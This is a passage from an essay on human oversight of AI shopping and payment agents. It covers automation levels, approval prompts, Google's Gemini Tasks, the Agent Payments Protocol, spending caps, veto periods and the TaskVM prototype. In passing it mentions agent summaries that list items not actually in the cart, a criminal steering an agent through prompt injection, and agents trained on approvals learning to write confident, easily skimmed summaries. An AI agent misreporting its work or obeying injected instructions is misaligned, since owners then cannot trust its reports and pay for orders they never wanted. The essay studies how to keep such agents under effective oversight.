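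For these reasons, the testers' 14 percent is probably too pessimistic for a checkout page, at least if the owner only has to approve payments. The findings on reading without noticing probably apply better, because they don't depend on how often the agent asks. But approval prompts may become more frequent. Suppose an agent also asks before it accepts a substitute product, changes a delivery address or sends a message to the driver. An owner who approves all three and then the payment, three times a week, would say "yes" four times in a row on each occasion and reach 80 prompts in less than seven weeks.

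## Which designs bring reliance on payments closer to what the agent deserves?

Besides showing fewer prompts, designers can decide how much of a purchase the agent handles, when the owner has to step in, and what happens if the owner ignores the phone.

### Four stages and ten levels

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a scheme for describing such choices. It divides a task into four stages: taking in information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over each stage to a different degree. In a grocery order, an agent might read the shop's listings, compare prices, choose the pasta, and then put it in the cart and pay.

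They described the degree of automation on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The levels in between include narrowing the options to a few (level 3), suggesting one (level 4), carrying out the suggestion if the person approves (level 5), giving the person a limited time to veto it (level 6), and acting first and then telling the person (level 7).

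They advised designers to consider first how a given level of automation would affect people's workload, awareness and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. They defined risk as the harm from an error multiplied by its probability, which is the p × L of the checking rule. For air traffic control, they recommended highly automated decisions only when the risk was low.

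### The cost of automating the choice

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They counted automation as more extensive if it covered later stages or reached a higher level within a stage. People with more extensive automation clearly did better while it worked and tended to have a lower workload. But they did worse when it failed, and they understood less of what was going on. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analyzing information to choosing an action.

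The trade-off may not hold for people who know the work well. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported not finding it among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator. A phone owner also has an easier job than someone who must take over a failing plant, because the owner only has to notice that a shopping cart is wrong.

If the boundary does lie between analysis and choice, a background agent crosses it well before payment, when it chooses the restaurant and the dish. Letting the owner pay gives back only the last step. An agent that offered three restaurants and let the owner pick one would stay closer to the safer side, though it would have to interrupt the owner earlier.

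Payment itself can sit at several levels. The table shows four arrangements and what happens in each if the owner doesn't respond.

| Arrangement | Approximate level | If the owner ignores the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Hand back the final step | 4 | The agent buys nothing |
| Ask for approval before buying | 5 | The agent buys nothing |
| Announce the purchase, then wait | 6 | The agent buys when the wait ends |
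| Approve in advance, under a cap | 7 | The agent buys if the price is low enough |

### Handing back the last tap

Gemini's screen automation uses the first arrangement. It protects owners from payments the agent might make while nobody is watching. It also suits people who are wary of letting an agent handle money, because they can still use the agent for everything else.

The drawback is that no payment goes through until the owner comes back. A busy person may find at seven o'clock that dinner has been sitting in the cart since half past five.

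The owner taps once whether the agent hands back the final step or asks for approval, so the main difference may be what the owner sees. A handover opens the shop's own checkout page, but an approval request may contain only the agent's summary, which could list items that aren't in the cart, as the log of the pizza order did.

No experiment has compared the two arrangements for payments. In the best evidence for either, people overseeing OpenAI's Operator almost always examined its actions when prompted, but they had no other task.

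### Asking before "Buy"

Google uses the second arrangement in Tasks, a mode of the Gemini app that carries out errands. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced on November 17 that Tasks was free in six countries, with new features starting in the United States. Tasks works mainly through websites rather than the phone's apps. It runs on a virtual machine that Google dedicates to each account, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026), so much of the work happens out of the owner's sight.

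Woodward, who runs the Gemini app at Google, described using it to buy a USB-C charger. Gemini compared chargers, asked about wattage and color, found a $10 discount code and checked out through Google Pay. The questions involved Woodward in choosing the charger as well as paying for it, and the meta-analysis suggests that people are most likely to lose track at the choosing stage.

Google designed Gemini to pause and ask before critical steps such as clicking "Buy", Newsroom America reports. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) adds that Gemini needs a person's approval before giving out payment details or private account information. Google's help page from October, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, written when the feature was still called Gemini Spark, likewise lists purchases among the steps that Gemini should ask the user to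 review and confirm, along with sending messages, changing data and submitting web forms. Google also warns there that these safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks".

According to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026), Tasks occasionally falls back on the first arrangement and leaves the final click to the user. Steele reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent and that United Airlines restricts agents on its platform. An owner may therefore have to approve one purchase in the Gemini app and finish the next on a shop's website, which makes it harder to form a habit of checking the same things each time.

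Asking first guards against the same error as a handover, but only if people read the question. Approval fatigue may be a smaller danger here than in coding, but the question can still arrive at a bad moment, and its details may look familiar. When someone buys a product directly in a Gemini chat, for example, Google Pay fills in the card and the address, and the user reviews them before paying, according to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*. This saves typing, but it also makes it easy to miss an outdated address.

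### What the payment token protects

Purchases in Tasks use the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for paying through an AI agent. According to AP2, the protocol's website, these rules are needed because existing payment systems are designed for orders placed by humans, so they have no secure way to check what an agent is allowed to buy, and it becomes unclear who is liable.

Google Cloud describes how an agent buys two concert tickets. The agent prepares a cart with the seller and contacts the buyer's digital wallet. The buyer picks a card, but the agent receives only a reference to it, such as the last four digits. The agent then shows the buyer the final cart, and the buyer approves it with a cryptographic signature. The agent passes this signed approval, called a cart mandate, to the seller. The seller's payment company uses the mandate to get a substitute for the card number, called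 a token, from the wallet and complete the purchase. For Tasks, Google worked with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on the tokens, which are available for supported cards.

The payment token helps if somebody tricks the agent into revealing the information it has, because the agent never has the full card number. But a secure payment doesn't stop the agent from ordering the wrong thing, such as four jars of sauce.

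The mandate has a similar limit. It shows that the owner approved a particular cart, which could settle a dispute over whether the agent went beyond it. But an owner who approved without reading will also find it harder to argue that the purchase was unauthorized. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) makes much the same point, that the protocol's records can show what each party saw but don't help when the agent buys something its owner did not approve.

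Google Pay has a separate protection against charging more than the user agreed to. Its Agentic checkout completes a purchase at selected American shops after the user confirms the price, and Google says the sale should go through only if the final total is the same or lower. If the agent buys the wrong item, Google tells the user to contact the merchant.

### Permission up to a limit

Owners can also set a hard spending cap in Tasks before it starts. Google describes the cap alongside the pause before "Buy", so it seems to be an extra limit rather than permission to buy without asking. The AP2 protocol does allow fully automated purchases, in which an agent creates the cart mandate by itself, but the agent first needs a more detailed approval that sets price limits, timing and other rules (SiliconANGLE, 2025). AP2's guidance recommends the protocol to merchants who want to sell to agents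 "in the user's absence".

Other companies offer similar controls. The brokerage Robinhood gives an agent a virtual card that the customer can delete at any time, with an optional monthly cap and alerts for purchases above a chosen amount, according to Fortune (2026). The payment company Stripe can restrict an agent's one-time card by amount, currency and merchant. It currently requires the customer to approve each request, but plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without asking, according to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*.

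A spending cap protects against large mistakes, including those a criminal might cause through prompt injection, even when the owner is asleep. It is much less useful against small mistakes. The $36 grocery order with the extra sauce, the old address and the unwanted subscription would pass a $40 cap despite its three mistakes. A cap on each purchase also doesn't limit total spending unless the number of purchases is limited too, since 20 orders at $40 come to $800.

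Approval in advance also guards against disuse, because it lets an owner benefit from a good agent without answering a question about every coffee. The checking rule gives a rough idea of how high to set the limit. Suppose a question interrupts the owner for two minutes, worth 67 cents at $20 an hour, and the owner catches 80 percent of errors. Asking is then worthwhile if

L > $0.67 / (0.8 × p).

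This means a loss of more than about $42 for an agent that gets 1 purchase in 50 wrong, and more than about $417 for one that gets 1 in 500 wrong. A $40 cap would be sensible for the first agent but needlessly strict for the second.

A cap normally applies to the price, but L is the amount the owner could not recover. A $60 sweater that the owner can return for $18 in postage and effort deserves less scrutiny than a $45 final sale, yet a $50 cap would stop the sweater and let the final sale through. A better rule would set a higher limit for purchases that the seller will refund. The raters in the shopping study made roughly this distinction, agreeing more about reversibility than about price. But the agent would have to read the refund terms correctly. If it mistook a final sale for a refundable purchase, it would apply the higher limit to money the owner could not recover.

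No experiment has tested whether people set caps at sensible amounts, or whether they check larger purchases more carefully when a cap means they no longer have to check small ones. Related evidence from the Yan study is discouraging, because people who wrote rules for an agent in advance still approved most of the unrequested purchases that those rules referred to them.

### Time to object

In the remaining arrangement, the agent announces a purchase and waits before making it. The purchase goes through without a reply, so a busy owner can check it when convenient and do nothing if it is right.

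The weakness of a veto period is that silence counts as approval. If an owner looks at the phone every 30 minutes and notices arrive at random moments, a five-minute veto period would let the owner see the notice in time for only about one in six purchases. A 30-minute period would always be long enough, but few people want to wait that long for a taxi. Delay is therefore better suited to buying a sweater than to ordering lunch. The design would also have to allow for changes in price and stock during the wait.

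After the agent pays, the owner can still limit the damage from a mistake by noticing it before the shop ships the order. Google has added a page called Agents to Google Wallet that lists purchases made through Gemini, with receipts, delivery updates and order confirmations. It launched only for people in the United States with a US payment profile, according to *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026). The page is in the Wallet app on iPhones, but Android users have to open it in a web browser.

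The page could help an owner discover an order they never wanted, but Google sends people to the merchant for cancellations and returns. Deleting an order from Google's separate "My orders" list doesn't cancel it, though somebody in a hurry might assume it does.

### A prototype with an honest undo

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a prototype that tracks what an agent's actions have changed and what the user can still reverse. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same. If someone postpones a briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but a flight booking should not. A separate AI checker then compares new screenshots with both requirements, so the agent can't simply declare the task finished.

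TaskVM divides an agent's actions into three types. The agent can fully reverse some, such as ticking a box on a form it hasn't submitted. It can only compensate for others, for instance by sending a correction after a mistaken message. TaskVM treats the third type, which includes completed payments, as irreversible. Before the user rolls back a task, TaskVM shows which steps it can and can't restore.

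For a grocery order, the owner could add "no subscriptions" to the list of things that must not change, and the checker might catch the ticked box before payment. But the owner would have to think of subscriptions beforehand. The checker may also miss the same problems as the agent, because Yang and colleagues used the same AI model for both.

In an automated test of 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 and 17 for two more conventional agents. It took about 2.2 times as long as the agent that scored 18. It also restored the original state in four of the six cases that called for it, a function the other agents lacked.

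Thirty-seven people then supervised an agent with both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window. They worked on office tasks, event scheduling, customer records and social messages. The agent's steps were prerecorded so that everyone would see the same errors with either interface. After a change or conflict in the apps, participants had to step in and correct the task without disturbing anything else.

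| Measure | TaskVM | Chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Feeling of control over recovery, from 1 to 7 | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Correct intervention by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Typical time to intervene | 85 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Participants who used the undo function | 11 | 2 |

People trusted the agent more and felt more in control with TaskVM. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. Several participants used undo without being prompted by the task, so people evidently want it.

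Participants' interventions were no more successful with TaskVM. If that is right, TaskVM raised trust without improving what people were trusting, and an interface that makes people feel they can recover could lead them to check less. Yang and colleagues instead interpret the equal scores as a sign that neither version gave people easier chances to intervene.

The scores are also strange because no participant succeeded with both interfaces. If success with one had no bearing on success with the other, about nine of the 37 should have. Something about the study's design, perhaps which task each person got with which interface, seems to have determined many of the outcomes, so the scores are weak evidence for either conclusion.

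The results on understanding are a little more encouraging. Participants answered every question about the state of the task correctly in 57 percent of cases with TaskVM and 45 percent with chat, while their average confidence was about 70 percent with both. There were only about 20 answers for each interface, so the difference could be due to chance.

In a later session, 14 participants returned to use TaskVM with a live AI model on their own tasks. There was no chat version for comparison, and those who returned had found TaskVM especially easy the first time. None of the tasks described in the study was a payment. The results therefore support telling people what they can undo, but don't show how that information affects what they buy.

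### A display for brief looks

Most of these designs depend on what a user can learn at a glance. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calm Agent* that designers should expect people to pay attention for a few seconds at a time while a task runs for minutes or hours. They describe three reasons users come back to a task: to change the goal (delegate), to use a control such as pause (adjust), or to see how things stand (check). Users should be able to do each of these without reading through an old conversation.

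The desktop prototype Orvlet shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, with its status and main control. The label becomes partly transparent after three seconds if nothing needs attention. If the agent needs information, its question appears in the label and stays until the user reads or dismisses it, without moving the cursor away from what the user is typing.

For purchases, the lasting question is the most useful part, because an owner could finish the email and find the order still waiting instead of tapping the notification to get rid of it. The fading label is riskier for purchases than for background music, where the user can hear that something is wrong. An agent that has added the wrong milk to an order wouldn't detect the mistake, so it wouldn't make its label visible again. Sidekick's changing colors had the same limitation.

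Jin and colleagues demonstrated Orvlet by playing music, showing clocks and a countdown, looking up the popularity of a software project and comparing two share prices. They did not run a user study. A mistake in any of these demonstrations would do almost no harm, so they don't show how prominent a payment request should be. The paper leaves that question open, along with what to do when several tasks need attention at once.

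### Do agents push people out of oversight?

Better displays may not be enough if using agents makes people worse at supervising them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that it does in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Agents can take harmful steps that nobody will catch by reviewing the final output, so someone has to supervise them while they work. This requires attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and knowledge of the task. But people who leave the work to an agent use these abilities less, so they are least prepared when the agent most needs correcting. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

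They add that the problem could reinforce itself. If a company trains an agent using approvals as a sign of success, tired users who approve everything will teach it to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is possible but has not been observed in shopping agents.

This position paper draws on existing research and reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence concerns programming, writing and other skilled work. With food orders, people seem more likely to lose track of what the agent has done than to forget how to judge a meal. Someone who hasn't opened a delivery app for a year may not know what lunch costs or that the app now preselects a subscription.

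Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than beginners did, which suggests that some people learn a different way of supervising.

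Some of their proposed remedies belong in workplaces. A household can't rotate its supervisors or separate the person who approves dinner from the person who eats it. Others could work on a phone:

- Before showing the cart, the agent could ask the owner what it should contain and roughly what it should cost. This would give the owner an answer of their own to compare with the agent's.
- For an expensive purchase, the agent could offer several options instead of one. This would return some of the choice to the owner as well as the payment.
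- The company could occasionally plant a mistake in a cart and see whether the owner catches it, then cancel the sale if they don't. It would be the most direct way to measure d, but owners would need to agree to it, and few would enjoy it.

All of these measures take time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. An owner who must take a quiz before buying coffee will probably turn the agent off or choose a less careful one, so these measures make sense mainly for purchases that are expensive and hard to reverse.

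### Is leaving the user to monitor abuse?

Telling people to watch a background agent seems close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation, because it leaves them a job they may be unable to do well. Google calls users' active supervision the most important protection in Gemini Spark, but lets them run up to 15 tasks at a time, which is more than anyone can watch. Google also warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

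Google has, however, clearly given some thought to the owner's role. It designed Tasks to stop before buying, lets people limit the amount, and keeps the card number from the agent. The criticism is therefore weaker for purchases, where the owner needs to look once, than for actions that depend on somebody noticing a problem as it happens. It would be stronger if the agent could pay without a spending limit and its owner were told to monitor it.

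Defenders of these products can also reply that nobody has to use them. Owners can decline the feature, turn it off or use it only for cheap purchases. Many will gain even from an imperfect agent. Suppose the agent saves two minutes, worth 67 cents, on each $30 order and gets 1 order in 50 wrong. If the owner spends 20 seconds carefully checking each order, the checking and the remaining mistakes cost about 23 cents per order, so the owner gains 44 cents. Without any check, the owner still gains about 7 cents on average.

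The reply is much weaker for a $600 non-refundable ticket. If left unchecked, the same agent would cost its owner an average of $12 in mistakes to save 67 cents of time. The owner might not realize this is a bad trade, because people who miss an agent's mistakes are often confident that they haven't missed any.

Parasuraman and Riley's objection was about whether designers had considered the person's job, so it also applies when the person is free to refuse that job. A company could answer it by testing people who have just returned from another task, counting how many wrong carts they approve, and letting the agent buy without asking only where uncaught mistakes are cheap or reversible.
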